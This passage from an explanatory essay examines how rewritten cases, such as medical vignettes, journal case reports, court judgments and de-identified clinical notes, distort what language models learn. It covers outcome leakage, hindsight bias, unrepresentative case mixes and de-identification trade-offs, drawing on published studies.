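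These results support vignettes as a cheap way to assess a group of doctors, but they are weaker evidence that a written case preserves a decision. An average can stay nearly the same while many individual decisions change, as in the effusion example. More importantly, there was no original patient. The researchers wrote the script first, then gave the same facts to the actor and the vignette. This tests whether doctors respond similarly to those facts on a screen and from an actor, but it can't show what a writer would lose in turning a real person into a script.

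The low chart scores matter more for training models, because a medical record is already a doctor's condensed version of the visit. Developers usually treat the record as the original and measure the damage done by later rewriting. An earlier study by Peabody's team, described by UCSF, found that records correctly noted a secondary illness in only 27 percent of cases. A rewritten note could therefore preserve the record's full meaning and still omit a condition, such as diabetes, that the doctor never wrote down.

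### What doctors know and what they do

In Delhi, vignettes gave a much less accurate picture of practice. In *Money for nothing*, Das and Hammer tested doctors on vignettes and then observed them at work a month later. The doctors did less for their patients than they knew they should, a difference researchers call the know-do gap.

The gap between how practitioners treat a written case and how they treat a patient in person can be very large. In *The know-do gap in quality of health care*, Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015) studied the treatment of childhood illness in rural India, where most practitioners have no formal training. When an actor presented a case of diarrhea, 71.9 percent prescribed something potentially harmful, compared with 20.9 percent when the case was written.

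Tuberculosis studies in Delhi and China found the same pattern. Researchers sent providers an actor posing as a patient, then returned weeks later with a vignette of the same case, a patient who had had a cough and fever for two to three weeks. According to *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, correct care meant ordering a chest X-ray or sputum test, or referring the patient elsewhere. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that providers used X-rays or sputum tests more often in the vignettes than with the actors, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. They also gave the actors more unnecessary drugs than they said they would in the vignettes.

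In the version of these vignettes described in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, one researcher played the patient and another recorded the provider's answers. The provider had to ask for information, as in a real visit, so the gap can't come from a writer supplying all the relevant facts. But the researchers told providers that this patient would follow any instructions. A real patient might refuse to pay for an X-ray or travel to the county hospital, and might expect to leave with some medicine.

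The American vignettes probably matched practice so much better partly because of effort. The physicians in the 2004 study knew that actors might visit during the coming year, which could have made them more careful with every patient. In Delhi, the gap between what doctors knew and what they did depended on how they were paid. *Money for Nothing* reports that the gap was smaller among private doctors who charged a fee for each service. The studies also measured different things. Peabody and colleagues averaged many steps, whereas the tuberculosis figures concern one crucial decision, where the gap can be much wider than in an average.

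A small study in Myanmar supports the explanation based on effort. In *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, Aung, Montagu and colleagues (2012) observed 20 practitioners as each examined a child with a fever. One to five days later, with an observer again present, each practitioner examined a doll while an actor played its mother. The average scores were almost the same, 46.8 out of 61 for the real children and 45.5 for the doll. All 20 practitioners belonged to a network that had trained them in treating malaria, so they had the knowledge and a reason to show it.

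Scores on some individual steps still differed between the real children and the doll, although the total didn't show it. The practitioners averaged 0.75 out of 1 with real children and 0.1 with the doll for checking whether the child was struggling to breathe, perhaps because a doll doesn't breathe. They averaged 1.55 out of 5 with the children and 0.3 with the doll for asking about earlier malaria drugs. They did better with the doll on some other steps, such as asking whether the child had passed black urine.

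Vignettes can also underestimate practice. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* compared the signs of illness that health workers in Ethiopia could name with those they checked in sick children. For diarrhea, 32 percent named blood in the stool as a sign, but 43 percent asked about it. This difference may be due to chance, though a routine question could plausibly come more easily in the clinic than in a test. The gap was reversed for pneumonia, where 76 percent named cough or fast breathing but only 47 percent asked about cough or difficulty breathing.

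So a vignette can contain everything needed for the right decision even when the decision doctors give on paper (Y in the earlier notation) differs from the one they make in practice. A developer who pairs the tuberculosis case with the Delhi doctors' vignette answers would teach a model to order an X-ray. Pairing it with what the same doctors did in practice would often teach the model to skip the test and prescribe unnecessary drugs. Real decisions are better for training a model to predict what doctors will do, but in these examples the vignette answers are better for training one to advise them.

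### Cues that belong together

A set of accurate vignettes can still mislead if it contains the wrong mix of cases. The psychologist Egon Brunswik worked on this problem decades ago. In his lens model, people can't see what they want to judge, such as whether someone needs emergency care, so they infer it from visible cues, such as age and pain. Their judgment is accurate when how heavily they rely on each cue matches how closely that cue correlates with the truth. The rheumatologists' formulas described how heavily the doctors relied on each cue.

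Brunswik argued that researchers should draw their test cases from the situations they want to learn about, which he called representative design. In systematic design, the usual alternative, they vary each cue separately. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem with systematic design, drawing on a 2004 review of Brunswik's ideas by Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage. Chest pain and shortness of breath most likely mean a heart attack in someone aged 85 and a panic attack in someone aged 20. Varying age independently of the other cues tends to remove such associations.

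An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain ask for advice, and a researcher tests two advice tools on a balanced set with 250 cases of each type.

| Type of case | Share who need emergency care | Real callers | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, breathless | 80% | 300 | 250 |
| Older, not breathless | 30% | 100 | 250 |
| Younger, breathless | 10% | 100 | 250 |
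| Younger, not breathless | 2% | 500 | 250 |

The first tool sends everyone who is breathless to the emergency department, and the second advises everyone to stay at home. Among real callers, the first tool is right 81 percent of the time and the second 71 percent. On the balanced set, accuracy falls to 64.5 percent for the first and 69.5 percent for the second, so the second tool scores higher even though it never identifies anyone who needs emergency care.

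The share of emergencies is nearly the same in both sets, at 29 and 30.5 percent. The ranking changes because most breathless callers in real life are older, while half of those in the balanced set are young. In real life, 62.5 percent of breathless callers need emergency care, so breathlessness is a good reason to send someone to emergency care. In the balanced set, only 45 percent need it. No individual case has lost any information, so checking each vignette against its original would reveal nothing wrong.

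Training on the balanced set would cause a similar problem for a model that used only breathlessness. A model that used both age and breathlessness could learn the correct probability for each type from either set. Balanced cases can help it do so, because they include more of the rare combinations and make it easier to separate the effects of age and breathlessness.

In *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models*, an earlier version of the RepVig study, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) state that a decision based on a traditional vignette "cannot be generalized to the environment of interest". That seems too strong for all written cases. The paper patients and the French vignettes were based on real people, so they kept many natural combinations of cues, and doctors judged them much as they had judged the real patients. The argument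 is more convincing for cases assembled from textbooks.

### Forty-five posts from real patients

For most of the past decade, researchers who tested symptom checkers, the apps that tell people whether to see a doctor, relied on textbook-style cases. Many used or adapted 45 vignettes that Semigran and colleagues published in 2015. One describes a man with "localized tenderness to palpation and erythema" on his lower eyelid. A patient would more likely write that the eyelid was red and sore. Clinicians also tend to write such cases already knowing the diagnosis and examination results.

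Kopka and colleagues instead collected two weeks of posts, 8,794 in all, from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions. They removed duplicates and posts longer than 1,000 characters, then drew posts at random until they had 45 with roughly the mix of symptoms that people enter into symptom checkers. They corrected typing errors and standardized units but made no other changes to the text. Two doctors independently decided whether each person needed emergency care, an ordinary appointment or only self-care, and discussed any disagreements.

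In one post, later summarized by Kopka and Feufel, the writer describes a dent in the lower leg after sitting with one leg crossed for about 20 minutes. This happens often and is usually painless, but the legs seem more swollen than usual. A textbook probably wouldn't include this example, because the writer may not have any medical condition.

The team asked 198 American laypeople to judge 20 posts each, entered the posts into 12 apps, and gave them to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the textbook-style vignettes, then on the real posts.

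| Who gave the advice | Overall | Emergency | Ordinary appointment | Self-care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 60.9 → 62.4 | 67.5 → 78.6 | 68.4 → 73.2 | 46.7 → 34.6 |
| 12 apps | 48.9 → 67.8 | 54.4 → 75.0 | 60.6 → 76.4 | 31.7 → 46.8 |
| 5 language models | 57.8 → 67.6 | 66.7 → 50.0 | 88.0 → 95.3 | 18.7 → 6.2 |

The apps and language models did better overall on the real posts than on the textbook cases. The language models did better because of the mix of cases, not because messy text is easier than tidy text. The textbook set had 15 cases at each level of urgency, while the real set had 2 emergencies, 30 ordinary appointments and 13 self-care cases, and language models are very good at recommending an appointment. If both sets had contained equal numbers at each level, the models' scores in the table would average 57.8 percent on the textbook cases and 50.5 percent on the real posts.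 Their ten-point gain would become a seven-point loss, though that loss depends heavily on the two emergencies.

The same adjustment barely changes the laypeople's or the apps' scores, so the mix of urgency levels doesn't explain the apps' improvement. But the apps' two scores came from tests done years apart, and on the real posts, the researchers counted an app as correct if either of the two students entering the case got the right answer. The language models were tested on both sets in the same two days, so their scores give a cleaner comparison.

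The models' accuracy on self-care fell from 18.7 percent (14 of 75 answers) to 6.2 percent (4 of 65). A drop is plausible, but the published significance test reports a standard error of 0.00 and a test statistic of about 450, which counts this small can't produce. A simple comparison of the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, and even that treats five models' answers to the same post as if they were independent.

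The low score may also reflect caution more than misunderstanding. A model that weights a missed illness 20 times as heavily as a needless appointment should recommend an appointment whenever the chance of needing one exceeds about 5 percent. It would then very rarely recommend self-care, even if it interpreted the post correctly. The doctors who set the correct answers evidently used a higher threshold.

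The ranking of the apps changed almost completely. Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh, while NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.1, so an app's score on the textbook cases would not help predict its rank on the real ones. Some of this change is due to chance, since a score based on 45 cases has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. The language models' order changed too, with Llama 2 moving from fifth to second, but the best and worst models were only 3.4 points apart on the real posts.

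The study can't show whether rewriting caused these changes, because the two sets describe different patients and also differ in wording, symptoms, urgency and difficulty. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the causes, and mention that real posts may be more ambiguous and contain expressions of anxiety. The older vignettes and their answers may also have been in the language models' training data. A clearer test would change only the text, by having clinicians rewrite the 45 posts as textbook vignettes and comparing the advice given on each pair.

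The real posts had also been filtered. After removing duplicates, the team excluded about a third of the remaining posts based on length alone. Of the 526 drawn at random, it rejected 46 for giving too little information and 86 for needing a picture. The excluded posts may be the kind that cause problems for a model in use.

### Newer models on the same posts

In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) gave the 45 posts to ten ChatGPT models in May 2025 and February 2026, asking each question ten times. With a standard prompt, the models were right 63.3 percent of the time on average. A tool that told everyone to make an ordinary appointment would have scored 66.7 percent.

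Newer models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before answering, scored 70.7 percent, the same as the older o3. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.0 percent, and its faster counterpart, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored 57.8 percent. All ten models recognized both emergencies every time, so most of the difference came from milder cases. In the 130 attempts where the doctors thought self-care was right, GPT-5.2 Thinking recommended it only once and GPT-5.2 Instant never did, while o4 mini high, an older, smaller model, recommended it 48.5 percent of the time.

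A different prompt changed some of these results. When Kopka and Feufel told the models to compare the post with typical cases and imagine following the advice, GPT-4.1's self-care accuracy rose from 0 to 43.8 percent. The posts were the same, so they must have contained information that GPT-4.1 could use but had missed or overridden with the standard prompt. The same instructions had almost no effect on GPT-5.2. Kopka and Feufel suspect that this version has generally shifted toward recommending professional care.

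The experiment didn't include textbook-style cases, so it shows how these models handle real posts but not whether they would do better on tidier cases. A single post is also easier than much of the input models get in use, such as a long conversation or a full hospital record.

### Choosing better test cases

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, turn the lessons of this work into a procedure called SCARF. Developers first state who will use the tool and for what decision, then sample real cases from that situation. Doctors agree on the correct answers, at least two people enter each case, and the results include accuracy at every level of urgency. Tools that do well are then tested with users and finally in a clinical trial, because good advice does little if people don't follow it. Kopka and Feufel recommend at least 45 cases, a number they chose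 because it was practical. That would be too few for emergencies if only 2 of the 45 were urgent, as in the real posts.

The way SCARF filters cases after an initial trial could undo some of the benefit of using real ones. Developers remove a case if the tools that get it right don't tend to score higher overall, and they may also drop cases that no tool gets right. This makes a test more consistent, but a case that every tool gets wrong may reveal a weakness they all share. If developers had tested only the two GPT-5.2 models, dropping such cases could have removed nearly all the self-care posts, along with the most important finding. Kopka and Feufel do allow developers to keep these cases if they are clinically plausible and doctors can solve them, and this should probably be the default.

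Larger datasets could help with the mix of cases. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes a method that condensed 50,000 assessments of patients' urgency into 514 vignettes. Each vignette has a weight, so that together they approximate the ages, symptoms and urgency of the original patients. The researchers plan to have experts improve the vignettes' "medical coherence" before publishing them. By contrast, *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* says the team deliberately left the 45 Reddit posts as patients wrote them, even where they might not make medical sense.

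## Cases written up after the outcome is known

Most written cases come from someone who knows the outcome, unlike the r/AskDocs posts, whose writers didn't know what was wrong with them. Suppose the valley fever test in the Bakersfield emergency note comes back positive, and a month later the doctor writes up the case for a journal. Bold type marks what the doctor didn't know when ordering the test.

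> **In late August**, a 46-year-old woman from Bakersfield **spent a weekend digging up her dry garden. Two weeks later** she developed a cough, fever and aching legs and back, **without a rash**. Azithromycin did not help. A chest X-ray showed a right lower lobe opacity, and **a CT scan found no mass**. What is the most likely diagnosis?

Every statement here could be true, but the case is still much easier than the original. The story now opens with the digging, which the doctor asked about only after the positive test, so the events run from cause to effect. The emergency note didn't say whether the patient had a rash. The writer reports that there was none because some people with valley fever get one, and mentioning it hints at which diseases to consider. The case also includes the result of a CT scan that nobody had ordered when the doctor made the decision. That result rules out a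 possible mass, a false lead that the emergency doctor had to take seriously.

This is outcome leakage, as in the effusion reports, but here the writer leaks the answer by choosing which facts to include instead of by changing a word. Deleting the diagnosis from the text therefore doesn't remove the leak.

### Knowing the ending changes what seems relevant

Psychologists call the underlying error hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reports experiments, first published in 1975, that compared people who were told how an event had supposedly turned out with people who weren't. Those told an outcome judged it to have been more likely. They also differed in which facts about the event they considered relevant. Both effects appeared whether or not the outcome was likely, and even when the reported outcome was false.

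The effect on relevance matters more for written cases. A doctor who condenses a long record keeps the details that seem relevant, and knowing the diagnosis changes which ones do. Fischhoff's participants judged facts but didn't write cases, so applying the result to case writing is an inference, though a plausible one.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate the original study, of which one succeeded and two failed. The successful attempt, with 890 participants, repeated another experiment from the original paper, not the one that measured relevance. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over the past fifty years, so the evidence for the general effect is stronger than the evidence for the finding about relevance. They have also found that warning people about the bias does little to reduce it, which is a reason to doubt that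 a writer can ignore the outcome just by deciding to.

Knowing the outcome can also teach a doctor something. Fischhoff's *Hindsight bias*, which looks back on this research, distinguishes the bias from genuine learning. A doctor who sees the positive test may be right to take aching legs more seriously next time, and a textbook should teach that. But it is a mistake for a developer to treat the textbook case as a sample of what a model will receive in an emergency department.

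### Facts the court wrote with its verdict

Court decisions provide the clearest evidence of what this does to a model, because the European Court of Human Rights publishes accounts of some disputes both before and after the judgment. The court hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights. For roughly 15 to 20 percent of applications, it sends the government a "communicated case", which summarizes the applicant's account and asks the government questions about it, often years before the judgment. The judgment has its own section on the facts, which the court compiles after hearing both sides.

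Researchers predicting the court's decisions mostly used the text of its judgments. According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), a 2016 study reported 79 percent accuracy on 584 cases, and a later one reached 82 percent on 11,000. The 2016 study had accidentally left some of the court's arguments in the text, including references to the outcome. Later researchers removed the arguments and kept the facts, reasoning that the facts might have been available before the decision.

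Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues tested that theory in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021). They trained three kinds of model to predict whether the court would find a violation, once using the facts from judgments and once using the communicated versions of the same cases. They always tested the models on cases from a later year than the training data. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct predictions using the judgment, then using the communicated case. The last row gives the score for predicting "violation" every time, calculated from the number of cases with and without a violation.

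| Model | Decided in 2018 | Decided in 2019 | Decided in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (counts words and short phrases) | 78 → 68 | 79 → 67 | 62 → 65 |
| H-BERT (neural network) | 84 → 68 | 92 → 65 | 56 → 62 |
| LEGAL-BERT (neural network trained on legal text) | 87 → 66 | 90 → 61 | 57 → 60 |
| Always "violation" | 60 | 58 | 67 |

For 2019, H-BERT's accuracy fell from 92 percent on judgments to 65 percent on communicated cases, only seven points better than always giving the same answer. The two neural networks had a clear advantage over the simpler model on judgments but no advantage on communicated cases. Tests on 2016 and 2017 showed the same pattern.

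The 2020 results don't match those of the other four years. Accuracy on judgments fell sharply, and every model did worse than always giving the same answer, whichever kind of text it used. Medvedeva and colleagues checked whether the length, vocabulary or countries of the cases had changed, but found no explanation. They treat 2020 as an anomaly, which is reasonable since the other years agree, but the unexplained drop means that nobody fully understands what the models were using.

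It's also unclear how much of the drop comes from leakage. The judgments' facts were slightly longer, about 2,000 words compared with 1,800, so Medvedeva and colleagues cut them to the same length and retested the SVM. Its scores barely changed, and they concluded that the ruling affects how the court words the facts. But the communicated case contains only the applicant's side, while the judgment also includes the government's side and whatever the court established in between. A model could do better on judgments because it has better evidence, even if the wording didn't reveal the ruling. A fairer comparison would give the model both sides' submissions, all written before the verdict.

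Like Liu and colleagues, Medvedeva's team trained and tested each model on the same kind of text, so the results don't measure transfer from judgments to pending applications. The team's public system doesn't require that transfer. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a website that forecasts pending cases from the communicated versions and shows the forecasts beside the eventual decisions. Its accuracy was around 70 percent.

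In 2023, Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and argued that relatively few of them predicted future judgments in any strict sense. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) explains that many of the 171 papers used the text of the final judgment, including the verdict, to "predict" the verdict. Such a program could be useful for sorting an archive, but not for deciding whether to bring a case.

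### Deleting the giveaway phrases

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, partly defend using judgments as training material. They studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, where researchers can rarely get documents from before the decision. Their models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 words long, that a language model had written from the judgment. The instructions for the summaries were designed to keep outcomes out, but in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6 percent), at least one of two legal experts found language that revealed the outcome.

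The best model used three-word phrases and scored 62.27 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes. Legal experts given the same summaries scored about 51. Watson and colleagues then had a language model pick out phrases that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". It chose 200 of the 5,000 phrases, and a model trained on those alone scored 56.07. When they deleted the 200 phrases from the test cases only, the original model's score fell to 60.85. When they also deleted the phrases from the training cases and retrained the model, it scored 61.62. They conclude that researchers can still use judgments if they check them for leaks.

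The list of phrases is a weak point. Two reviewers checked a sample of 30 and agreed with each other on 73 percent, while the language model agreed with one of them on 67 percent and the other on 53 percent. One of the listed phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like the beginning of "unauthorised deduction from wages", a type of claim a worker would name when filing. So part of the 56.07 probably reflects legitimate information. The list may also miss phrases that do reveal the outcome, in which case 61.62 overstates performance without leakage.

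A larger problem is that deleting phrases can't restore facts that the judge left out. If a judge who rejects a claim mentions only the evidence against it, deleting "claimant failed to" will still leave a summary that favors the employer. Checking for such omissions would require the original claim and response forms, which Watson and colleagues say are largely inaccessible.

### Training on published case reports

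Medical journals publish thousands of case reports, and developers have started turning them into training data. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) began with 98,994 reports and kept 14,489. A language model read each full report, including the diagnosis, and chose where to cut it off. The researchers told it to present only what doctors knew before they had a working list of possible diagnoses, and to leave out wording that hinted at the answer. A second model then removed cases that gave the answer away or contained too little information to reach it.

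Four physicians reviewed 100 of the converted cases. They found no invented details in 98 percent, and judged the diagnosis faithful to the report and reasonable to infer in 92 percent. These figures are evidence that the conversion was accurate. But the reviewers compared each case with the published report, not with the patient's original notes, so they couldn't check what the report's writers had selected or omitted.

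Choosing a cut-off afterward is hard even with these checks. In the example that Wu and colleagues print in full, a 47-year-old woman has a small breast lesion, and a needle biopsy shows an early, common form of breast cancer. The case stops when she chooses to have the breast removed. The diagnosis labeled correct is sebaceous carcinoma, a different cancer, and the attached reasoning relies on the appearance of the tumor cells, which the case leaves out. The cut-off removed the decisive evidence, so a model trained on this example would learn to guess a rare disease from ordinary findings. Training on case reports already encourages such guesses, because doctors usually write them about rare or complex diseases.

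The reasoning in the training set is retrospective too. Wu and colleagues extracted the reasons each case report gave for accepting or rejecting each diagnosis, then had a model join them into a continuous account. They instructed the model to change the past tense to the present, as if it were considering each possibility for the first time. The result reads like someone working toward a diagnosis, but the doctors who wrote the underlying arguments already knew the final diagnosis.

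Training on these accounts did raise scores. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave the right diagnosis on a single attempt in 16.1 percent of the MedCaseReasoning test cases before training and 27.8 percent after. Wu and colleagues also tested it on 302 cases from hospital conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where its score rose from 7.0 to 16.9 percent. MedReason-8B, which had already been trained in medical reasoning, improved only from 16.9 to 17.9 percent on the journal cases, although its gain was larger when it had ten attempts.

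The journal cases are longer and come from a different source, so the gains aren't limited to one format. But both test sets consist of cases published after doctors had settled on a diagnosis. Wu and colleagues didn't test the models on notes written before diagnosis, and they acknowledge that a single case presentation leaves out how doctors revise their ideas as results arrive.

### Diagnosis in stages

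A case that unfolds in stages comes closer to this. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models first had to name the diseases worth considering (the differential diagnosis), and later chose tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment. Failure rates on the differential often exceeded 80 percent. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time when they had all the pertinent information.

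The contrast depends heavily on how failure is defined. Each question required selecting every correct option from a list, and an answer failed if it missed one or included a wrong one. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole list right only about 20 percent of the time and fail the other 80 percent. The accuracy scores, which evidently give partial credit, show a much smaller gap. Accuracy was 8 points lower on the differential and 13 points higher on the final diagnosis than on questions about which tests to order.

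Rao and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of reasoning skill and write that the models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers. The failure rate can't establish that, because listing one disease too many counts as a failure just as naming only one does.

The early questions asked which diseases were plausible so far, and a skilled doctor should be able to answer that from what the vignette has revealed. They didn't ask for the final diagnosis, which nobody could name before seeing the evidence for it. If the answer key is fair, the early failures reflect a weakness in the models rather than a lack of information. But the people who wrote the key knew the final diagnosis and may have thought some possibilities more obvious than they were.

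The study can't settle this, because the later questions came with more information and also required a different kind of answer. Asking for the single most likely diagnosis at every stage would show how much the added facts help. Giving doctors the same stages would show how much of the remaining error is avoidable. Rao and colleagues didn't compare the models with doctors. They also left optional reasoning settings off and finished their analysis in December 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

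The high final scores also come from vignettes, whose writers had already picked out the pertinent facts.

### Cutting the record at the moment of decision

The obvious remedy is to build cases from records made at the time. For the Bakersfield patient, a developer would keep only the entries dated before the doctor ordered the valley fever test. The test result could then serve as the correct answer without appearing in the case.

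Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, used 102,721 American civil lawsuits to train and test a model that forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The model made a forecast each time someone filed a document, using only the record up to that point. They left out the filing that recorded the outcome and everything dated the same day or later. The model could compare a lawsuit only with similar ones that had ended before that lawsuit began. They trained it on the earliest 80 percent of cases and tested it on the rest.

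A language model summarized every filing, so these are rewritten cases too. But it summarized each document separately, which kept later events out of the summaries of earlier documents. A developer could summarize hospital notes the same way.

The forecasts were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for always predicting a settlement. That isn't directly comparable with the 92 percent from Strasbourg, because the courts differ and there were three possible outcomes here instead of two. About one forecast in twenty put the probability of a win or a loss above 90 percent, and 95 to 97 percent of those were correct. Forecasts didn't become more certain as a lawsuit went on, once Lera and colleagues accounted for its total length. A judgment that makes the result look inevitable may therefore describe a dispute that was hard to predict until the end.

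Forecasting at every filing also keeps the model from learning that it always has enough evidence to decide. A model would learn this from medical records that always stop just before the diagnosis, but doctors aren't told when the evidence is sufficient. A better medical dataset would also include earlier points in the case, such as a visit to urgent care when the right decision might have been to wait.

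Limiting a case record to what was written before a given date doesn't supply information that nobody recorded. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, makes this point about JURI SAYS, which forecasts court decisions using only part of what the judges considered. Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the lawsuits that were hardest to predict were inherently unpredictable or depended on private information. A doctor's decision may depend on how ill the patient looked, and if the record omits that detail, a correct decision can seem arbitrary.

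Early records can also contain other people's judgments. Medvedeva and colleagues describe a study that tried to predict which complaints against American lawyers would lead to an investigation. The best score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.52 using the text of the complaint and 0.70 after adding codes assigned by intake staff. Staff assigned the codes before the decision, so using them isn't leakage, but a model that depends on them will work only where staff have already assessed the complaint.

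Finally, the model may remember the outcome from its original training. In a test described in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a model had to forecast the outcome of a 2018 American appeal as if the court hadn't yet ruled. With a hint about the date in its prompt, it gave a probability of exactly 0, which was correct, and all five of its supporting claims described the ruling. A method that blocked court records from after the cut-off produced a probability of 0.15. This was an extreme example, and legal forecasts in the same tests generally relied less on such claims than forecasts in other fields did.

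*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that models had memorized European Court cases, especially famous ones. The researchers switched to recent cases to reduce the overlap with the models' training data, which left only 30 cases. They still took the facts from the published judgments, so this did not remove the court's hindsight. Models are less likely to have memorized unpublished hospital notes than judgments or journal reports, but privacy rules usually require someone to alter the notes before a developer can use them.

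## Removing names, dates and places

Safe Harbor is the American method of de-identification that removes 18 kinds of identifier. A hospital that uses it must also know of no way to identify a patient from what remains. HHS also describes an alternative, Expert Determination, in which someone with statistical training examines the data and documents why the risk of identifying a patient is very small. After either process, the hospital can share the records freely. Most of Safe Harbor's 18 identifiers, such as phone numbers, email addresses and license plates, play no part in a medical decision.

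The rules on places, dates and ages can remove medical evidence. A hospital must remove any place smaller than a state, except that it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must delete the day and month of any date connected with the patient, but may keep the year. It may give exact ages up to 89 and must group everyone older as "90 or older". HHS concedes that de-identification loses information and still leaves a small risk of identification.

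The ZIP code exception could keep the valley fever note useful. Bakersfield's ZIP codes start with 933, so a hospital could replace the patient's address with those three digits and still show that she lives where the disease is common. But the doctor wrote down the city, not the ZIP code, and software that only deletes identifiers won't replace the city with those digits.

### Finding the identifiers

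Hospitals with millions of notes use software to find the identifiers. If the software misses a name, it exposes a patient, and if it marks an ordinary word by mistake, it removes text that may matter medically. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024), in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, give the example of a detector that mistakes "fracture" for an identifier and replaces it with something irrelevant.

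Software detects some types of identifier much more accurately than others. For *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*, Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022) ran a detector on over 2 million Swedish hospital records. In tests, it found 97 percent of last names, and 96 percent of what it marked as last names were correct. It found only 35 percent of ages, and 47 percent of what it marked as ages were correct. It marked about 2 million items as ages in the full collection, so if the test figure held there, more than a million of those were not ages.

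A newer system, MedDeID, runs on a hospital's own computers. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) tested it on 300 Dutch-language notes from Antwerp University Hospital. It caught 98.9 percent of the identifying text and removed 0.24 percent of the rest, or about four characters per note, mostly at the edge of a real identifier. Two physicians who marked the same notes by hand caught 98.8 and 98.5 percent and removed 0.17 and 0.36 percent, though they had helped write the answer key.

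The same model caught only 87.0 percent of the identifiers in 100 notes from a general practice. A version trained only on made-up notes caught 90.3 percent, probably because it had seen names and dates in more formats. But it also removed 1.22 percent of the other text, compared with 0.29 percent for the hospital-trained model. A detector from OpenAI removed 11.46 percent, or about one character in nine. A developer who compared only how many identifiers each system caught would miss these deletions. Even a system that removes little other text may delete medically important words such as "mass" rather than words such as "the".

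### One note, three treatments

Once the software has marked the identifiers, the hospital can delete every sentence that contains one, or replace each identifier with a placeholder or a realistic substitute. The table shows the start of the invented emergency note under each method. The vital signs and X-ray result that follow in the note contain no identifiers.

| Method | Start of the note |
|---|---|
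| Original | Ellen Marsh, 46F, 118 Cutler Rd, Bakersfield CA. Seen 9/14/25. Cough, fever, tired x 9d, legs and back ache. Urgent care 9/8 gave azithro, no better. |
| Sentence deletion | Cough, fever, tired x 9d, legs and back ache. |
| Placeholders | NAME, 46F, STREET, CITY CA. Seen DATE 2025. Cough, fever, tired x 9d, legs and back ache. Urgent care DATE gave azithro, no better. |
| Realistic substitutes | Joan Keller, 46F, 52 Alder St, Eureka CA. Seen 5/2/24. Cough, fever, tired x 9d, legs and back ache. Urgent care 4/26 gave azithro, no better. |

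Deleting sentences loses the most information. It removes the patient's age and sex and the antibiotic that didn't help, because each was in a sentence with a name or a date. Placeholders keep those facts but lose the six days between the two visits. Substitute names and dates keep that interval too, because the software moved both dates back by 500 days.

However, the substitutes also add false evidence. The patient now lives on California's cool northern coast, where valley fever is rare, and she falls ill in spring instead of late summer. Readers have no reason to doubt the substituted city, whereas a placeholder would at least show them that something is missing. A model trained on many such notes would learn that valley fever is equally likely anywhere in California.

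Date shifting moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. MedDeID shifts vague dates as ranges, so a shift of ten days turns "May 2023" into "May/June 2023". It also gives infants' ages in units finer than years, because a pediatrician needs to know whether a "0-year-old" is two months old or eleven. When Hellemans and colleagues tested these conversions on dates and ages that people had already marked, 0.8 percent failed in the hospital notes and 3.0 percent in the general-practice notes, mostly because of unsupported or invalid formats.

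Shifted dates can help an attacker work out how far they were moved. Staff created 91.4 percent of the Antwerp notes between Monday and Friday. If a patient's shifted record is nearly empty on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, an attacker can infer that those days were originally the weekend and rule out six-sevenths of the possible shifts. Hellemans and colleagues recommend a separate shift for each patient or hospital stay, of more than a year where feasible. A shift of exactly 104 weeks would keep both the weekday and the season, moving the emergency visit to September 17, 2023. But if a hospital used only shifts like that, an attacker would have very few to try.

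### Effects on trained models

*Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?* (Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller, 2022) altered the training text in seven ways and tested the resulting models on unaltered text, which directly tests whether what they learned transfers. The table gives the percentage change in score, compared with the best model trained on unaltered text, for four of the seven methods on four of the six datasets.

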